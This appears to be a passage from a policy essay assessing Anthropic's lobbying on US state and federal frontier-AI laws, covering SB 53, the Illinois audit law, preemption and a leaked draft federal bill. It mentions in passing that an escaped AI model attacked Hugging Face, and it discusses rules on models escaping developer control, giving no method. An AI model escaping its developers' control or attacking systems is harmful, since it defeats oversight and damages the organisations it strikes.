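The first claim is about bills, and the four states have not passed laws to match. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in late October 2026, lists frontier AI laws only in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic may have worked hard in the other states and lost. That would be some evidence of its intentions, but little evidence that SB 53 opened the way for stronger laws. These bills have yet to achieve much by Amodei's standard of what can pass.

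His claim about Illinois has better support. Anthropic backed the stricter HB 4705, and its lobbyist, James Hartmann, told the Senate Executive Committee that the company supported SB 315. IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* quotes Fernandez saying "enforceable accountability matters more than ever" and calling the bill a new standard for other legislators. So Anthropic publicly supported the audit while legislators could still remove it, which it had not done in California.

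Calling Anthropic "instrumental" goes further, since it implies that the law would have failed or been weaker without the company. The bill received no votes against it in the House and five in the Senate, so it could have lost many supporters and still passed. The companies' endorsements may have made the vote lopsided, or legislators may have wanted the audit regardless.

If a safety bill needs a large company to drop its opposition, as Amodei says of SB 1047, OpenAI may deserve at least as much credit as Anthropic. In Illinois, OpenAI went from backing a liability shield in April to endorsing outside audits in May. Anthropic's public attack on the shield might have contributed to this change, but so might the bill's poor reception from everyone else. Accounts from Edly-Allen or the other negotiators would be better evidence of Anthropic's role than Amodei's post.

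### Why the strictest bills failed

CSIS compared six bills with European rules, voluntary commitments and Anthropic's own proposal. It found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those close to industry practice became law. This finding is consistent with either side's view of Anthropic.

A defender would say that SB 53's level reflects what was politically possible, and that Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and signing of SB 53 fit that explanation. In this view, Anthropic understood the political limits early, and critics blame it for limits that others imposed.

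A critic would reply that Anthropic was partly responsible for the limits, since it helped create the practice that the laws mirror. In July 2025 it published a transparency proposal and recommended it for both state and federal law. Once a respected developer has said that a light rule is enough, a legislator who wants a stricter one has to explain why.

Every framework CSIS compared, except Anthropic's, requires security measures such as protecting a model's weights from theft. CSIS found this surprising. It counts against the idea that states simply copied Anthropic, because they required something the company's proposal left out. It also suggests that Anthropic's proposal set a low standard, as the critics would expect.

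The loss of the shutdown requirement fits the defenders' reading better. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has kept that part of SB 1047, but Anthropic had not asked the legislature to delete it in 2024. It disappeared because it was among SB 1047's most controversial provisions.

CSIS's pattern also rests on very few cases. Only one of the six state bills CSIS covers, SB 1047, was vetoed, and Newsom may have vetoed it for reasons unrelated to its strictness.

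Illinois is harder to fit to either reading. The audit requirement failed in California and New York in 2025, when Anthropic was publicly advocating transparency, and passed almost unanimously in Illinois in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Amodei can take this as confirmation that a safety bill needs some industry support. But if company support matters that much, Anthropic's failure to ask publicly for audits in 2025 may have hurt the requirement's chances in California and New York, which is an awkward conclusion for the company.

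### What else changed in 2026

Changes in AI between 2025 and 2026 complicate the comparison between the two years. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS credits this with significantly increasing the Trump administration's concern about frontier AI safety. The White House briefly considered requiring a government review of the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June was voluntary. If Mythos could influence an administration that opposed AI regulation, it could presumably also influence legislators in Illinois, who were holding their hearings that same month.

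Illinois probably did not get the idea of audits from Mythos, since at least some of the nearly four dozen bills considered at those hearings must have been written before it. California and New York had also considered audits in 2025. Mythos may have made an audit requirement easier to pass.

Illinois politicians mostly gave other reasons. Edly-Allen cited how fast AI was spreading, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Netflix took ten years. At the signing, Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to act, saying that many were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Trump had warned states in December not to regulate AI, but Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that some were increasingly regulating it six months later. The warning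 may even have made signing more attractive to a Democratic governor.

The attack on Hugging Face could have influenced later proposals but not the Illinois law, because OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack two weeks after Pritzker signed the law.

Anthropic also cited new capabilities as its reason for wanting more than transparency. That is a sensible reason to change position, but it weakens the company's claim that SB 53 led to the stronger bills. Legislators who had watched the events of 2026 might have wanted outside checks even if California had passed nothing. SB 53's clearest contribution was a text they could copy, which probably helps explain how Illinois passed SB 315 in both houses within about two weeks of introducing it.

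## The federal bill Anthropic drafted in 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic's staff, that would have overridden what New York and Illinois had added to SB 53. Nobody disputes that Anthropic wrote this bill, whereas critics have to work out how much of the wording of SB 1047 and SB 53 was due to the company.

### How a federal law can weaken the rules

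New York and Illinois require AI developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Anthropic's draft federal bill allowed 15 days and would have overridden state rules on incident reporting, according to 陈 (2026) in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*. The bill would therefore have added a federal reporting duty but weakened the rules overall by removing the states' shorter deadlines.

Preemption also blocks laws that states have not written yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state laws are worth 30 today and that states would add 15 a year. A federal law worth 50 that freezes state law is better for a little over a year. After two years it is worse, at 50 against 60, and the gap keeps growing. A federal floor worth 50 would avoid this problem, as would a federal agency that tightened the rules as fast as the states would have.

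Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, defends the patchwork that critics of state laws usually complain about. He argues that many legislatures working in parallel will find ideas that a single regulator would miss. He wants Congress to set minimum standards for the risks it is best placed to handle, such as threats to national security, and let states go further.

Any federal AI law may still have to preempt state laws to pass. Many Republicans want preemption, but a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the Institute for Law & AI calculated that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators, who would expect something in return. Safety duties are an obvious concession, so the terms of the trade matter a great deal.

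### The Obernolte-Trahan proposal

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed such a trade in June 2026. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks while barring states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which was based on the draft.

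In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had publicly proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written.

The power to write detailed rules impressed him most. The draft gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal body, $100 million a year and the job of licensing outside auditors. The Center could revoke an auditor's licence, set minimum requirements for audits and make rules on conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Under SB 53, Elon Musk's company xAI can comply with a framework that describes its precautions only briefly, and Bullock saw no realistic way for California to make the company add detail.

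The draft also had gaps. It let the government penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but left unclear what would happen if the auditor found the company's precautions inadequate. It protected whistleblowers only if they reported a breach of federal law, and state laws already protected those reports. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix both problems.

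Bullock's main objection was to preemption. The draft overrode any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, a phrase no earlier federal law had used. He expected judges to look at what a state law did rather than how it was worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it amounted to an order to slaughterhouses. By that reasoning, a child safety rule for chatbots might be preempted if companies could comply only by training their models differently.

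He worried even more that preemption would block the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks would be harder to deny. But he would have accepted what he called one-to-one preemption, in which a federal rule replaces only state rules on the same subject, such as audits or reporting. He also thought doing nothing was no longer defensible.

### Anthropic's position before the leak

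Anthropic had a good record on preemption until then. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the company later funded opposition to the anti-regulation committee Leading the Future. In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal standards are set*).

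That month the company also published its Advanced AI Framework, the plan its staff later based the draft bill on. In an accompanying essay, Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency to "more serious and binding regulation". He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI for specifying preemption in far more detail than the tests and evaluators its plan depended on.

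On 12 June the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, one of its most capable models. Bullock wrote that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public entirely, without due process. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. By the time its staff circulated the draft bill, the company had strong reasons to fear arbitrary use of government power.

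### How the draft would have worked

The June framework covered companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. 陈 counts only five that clearly qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Under the draft bill, covered developers would write a safety framework, publish transparency reports and protect internal whistleblowers.

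Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the developers' models and practices. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

To block the model, Commerce would then have to petition a federal court (in Washington, D.C., according to 陈) and make its own detailed case. Stanciuc reported that it would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

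The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model will help an amateur make a dangerous virus in one attempt out of twenty, and Commerce agrees that the safeguards are poor. But nobody knows of a terrorist using the model, so the developer can argue that mass death is possible rather than imminent. The model could stay on sale while the judge considered that argument, and the developer might win.

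The imminence test dates from Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047. By 2026 Amodei was asking for firmer rules, but his staff's draft still had the same test for stopping a model.

### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of the two bills. The table combines that comparison with Bullock's account of the earlier June discussion draft, and marks details that come from that draft.

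| | Obernolte and Trahan | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' qualifications | Standards and licences | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Conflicts of interest | June draft: regulators write rules | Developer may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Power to tighten the rules | June draft: broad, for audits and safety frameworks | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
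| Dangerous models | June draft: no clear power to act on a bad audit | Commerce may ask a court to block a model, under a demanding test |
| State frontier AI laws | Overridden; June draft: for three years | Overridden |
| State child safety laws | Exempt | Exempt |
| State suspension of a model over catastrophic risk | No specific ban | Banned |
| Developers' own security | Weaker | Stronger |
| Escaped models and automated AI research | Weaker | Better provisions |

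Anthropic's draft was therefore stronger in places. Its containment rules were a significant addition, because an escaped model had attacked Hugging Face that summer. The draft also expressly gave the government the power to block a model, which Bullock could not clearly find in the June proposal. But that power would have little effect if Commerce could hardly ever meet the conditions for using it.

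The preemption in Anthropic's draft was arguably more reasonable by Bullock's one-to-one standard than that in the June proposal. It mostly overrode state rules on subjects that the federal text also covered, and it did not override state rules on child safety. But in exchange, states would have received evaluators without licences and a regulator without rulemaking power, which are a poor substitute for the right to pass stricter laws later.

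### The objections and Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. He said the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices that had wanted to see it in that form. He also said the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law.

Mowshowitz, who reprinted the reply, was not persuaded. He argued that people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what is in it, even if they would privately like more. Hashim thought the timing made the offer worse, since the FRONTIER Act dated from before a summer of accidents that had made stronger rules easier to pass. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that bipartisan Senate talks in September were still the most likely route to a federal law that year, and that the negotiators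 disagreed about how far to go. A weak bill from the company best known for safety could have helped the negotiators who wanted to do less.

#### Evaluators

Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He had made the same criticism of the Illinois law in July, but there he blamed the state's limited capacity rather than the drafting, an explanation that does not apply to a federal bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a bill overriding many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that "can evolve in time".

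Cimino said Anthropic would make it clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators. That would partly answer the objection, because a state could then require evaluators to be licensed. But it would not provide the federal rules Bullock wants, since he argues that states lack the staff and expertise to run a complex audit system.

#### Blocking a model

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. Commerce would have had to prove the harm of leaving it in use, so the judge would have heard about it anyway. But a judge who found both sides' cases strong would have had written instructions to consider only the harm of blocking the model.

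Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. A month later, Bonta filed California's lawsuit against OpenAI under older state laws. The draft might not have stopped that whole case, but it was written to stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

Cimino replied that the power to halt a model was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He wanted a court to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as it can when a workplace is dangerous. He accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, but promised only further discussion.

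His comparison with workplace safety works against the draft. Mowshowitz noted that under the federal workplace law, the government can get a temporary order from a judge before the employer has been notified of the case. That law also applies when a danger could kill or seriously injure a single worker. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to act at least as fast on AI, taking the model down first and arguing afterwards. He thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first, though he accepted that officials could abuse such a power, or the threat of it.

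The Fable 5 episode shows that Anthropic had a better argument for limiting arbitrary orders than its critics acknowledged. But Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and national security powers in place. If so, officials could have repeated the order that hurt Anthropic most, while the new process for handling dangerous models openly would have been too hard to use. The draft did bar other agencies from suspending models, so a court might have had to decide whether an export order with the same effect counted as a suspension.

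#### The threshold

As Cimino said, the figures of 50 people and $1 billion came directly from California law. But SB 53 uses them to help define which risks a company must plan for and describe, while Anthropic's draft used them to determine when the government could stop a model. A high threshold does much less harm in a disclosure rule than in an emergency power, where it keeps officials from acting to prevent a smaller disaster.

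陈 observes that no publicly known AI accident has reached the threshold. This test is slightly unfair because the draft concerned imminent harm, and a small accident can be evidence of a larger one to come. After the attack on Hugging Face, however, Commerce would have had to convince a judge that the next escape was imminent and would do more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injured nobody would have been weak evidence for either claim.

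Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" but did not name a new figure. He also said the threshold did not excuse companies from liability. His point about liability addresses concerns about compensation after a disaster, but not about preventing one.

#### State law

Cimino conceded most on preemption, admitting that the language was "not precise enough" and promising to rewrite it. He said Anthropic wanted any override of state law to be narrow. He said the draft already favoured the states where it was ambiguous and left them in charge of child safety, whistleblowers and liability under common law, the rules that judges develop through their decisions. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not constrain regulation.

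He also wanted states to have a role in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. That would let a state require an off switch but might not let a state court order the company to use it. The reply did not say whether Anthropic would drop the ban on state suspensions, the part of the preemption clause that went beyond the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's state and federal lobbying also conflicted. Its state team was urging states to pass tougher laws, while its draft federal bill would have overridden state laws on outside evaluation. An uncharitable reader would conclude that Anthropic was telling different audiences different things. Alternatively, the two teams may simply have failed to coordinate, which Amodei's later explanation somewhat supports.

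### Bullock's challenge and Amodei's answer

Bullock challenged Anthropic to let people judge it by its actions rather than its essays. Amodei answered in the December post that also contained his account of SB 1047. He said congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and the team had gone beyond its task by turning the ideas into a complete document. The preemption language was too broad. He had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

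This explanation is believable, since chief executives do not read everything their staff send to Congress, but it is a weak defence. Legislators could not have known that Amodei had not approved the document, and the company corrected it only after the leak. Cimino had also presented the draft as a faithful translation of the framework, whereas Amodei said the team had exceeded its instructions. Amodei still maintained that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

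Amodei promised that Anthropic would support five measures he had proposed a week earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as the minimum for an effective AI safety law. He wanted to slow development enough to make it safe, but he still opposed stopping it completely.

| Measure | What it involves | Nearest provision in the October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports |
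| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee check the company's precautions | Outside evaluation |
| A speed limit on AI that improves AI | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors | Some provisions on automated research |
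| Pacing the frontier | Capabilities advance only as safety keeps up | Court orders against imminent disasters |

Under the second measure, the government would license the evaluators, which reverses one of the draft's worst features. Amodei also wrote that the government should be able to block the release, training or internal use of any model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a clear administrative process. He did not mention imminence there. He added that federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further "in most areas". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him about both state law and liability.

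Amodei wanted to keep existing liability in full, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit just by complying with AI rules. He also rejected the idea that liability alone could make AI safe. However he described the company's position, this was a substantial change from Anthropic's 2024 proposal for California.

The waiting period would be the hardest measure for Anthropic to support, because it would delay the most profitable use of its best models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He welcomed the proposed wait but wanted a longer one. Anthropic was already trying a voluntary 14-day wait, which he thought would add about two weeks of delay if the company kept it up. Both estimates are very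 uncertain.

Lifland disagreed more deeply with the fifth measure. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that become more capable without becoming safer, because people could argue endlessly about whether a model is safe enough. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the essay also got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Anthropic's support will not be enough to pass the five measures, and their failure would not show that the company had broken its word.

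### What would count as keeping the promise

The easiest test is to read the revised bill, if Anthropic publishes it. Outsiders could check whether it has the government license evaluators, lets Commerce update the rules, lets officials act against a serious risk before it becomes imminent, and still allows states to suspend a dangerous model. A bill could include all five measures by name and still be weak, for example if it let developers choose their own embedded evaluators or set a waiting period of only a few days.

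Anthropic's early support for the Illinois audits is a better model than its late endorsement of SB 53. While negotiations were still open, the company would have to say publicly which provisions it wanted to keep, and object if they were removed.

The most convincing evidence of Anthropic's sincerity would be a decision against its own interests. Congress may well offer a bill with light duties and broad preemption, which would suit Anthropic because it already does most of what such a bill would require. Opposing that bill would show that Amodei meant what he wrote about a floor. Lobbying for a compulsory waiting period would also show this, because the 14-day trial is voluntary and Anthropic can end it whenever a rival gets too close.

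According to EconoTimes, Amodei said he would personally join the lobbying at both the state and federal levels in the coming months.
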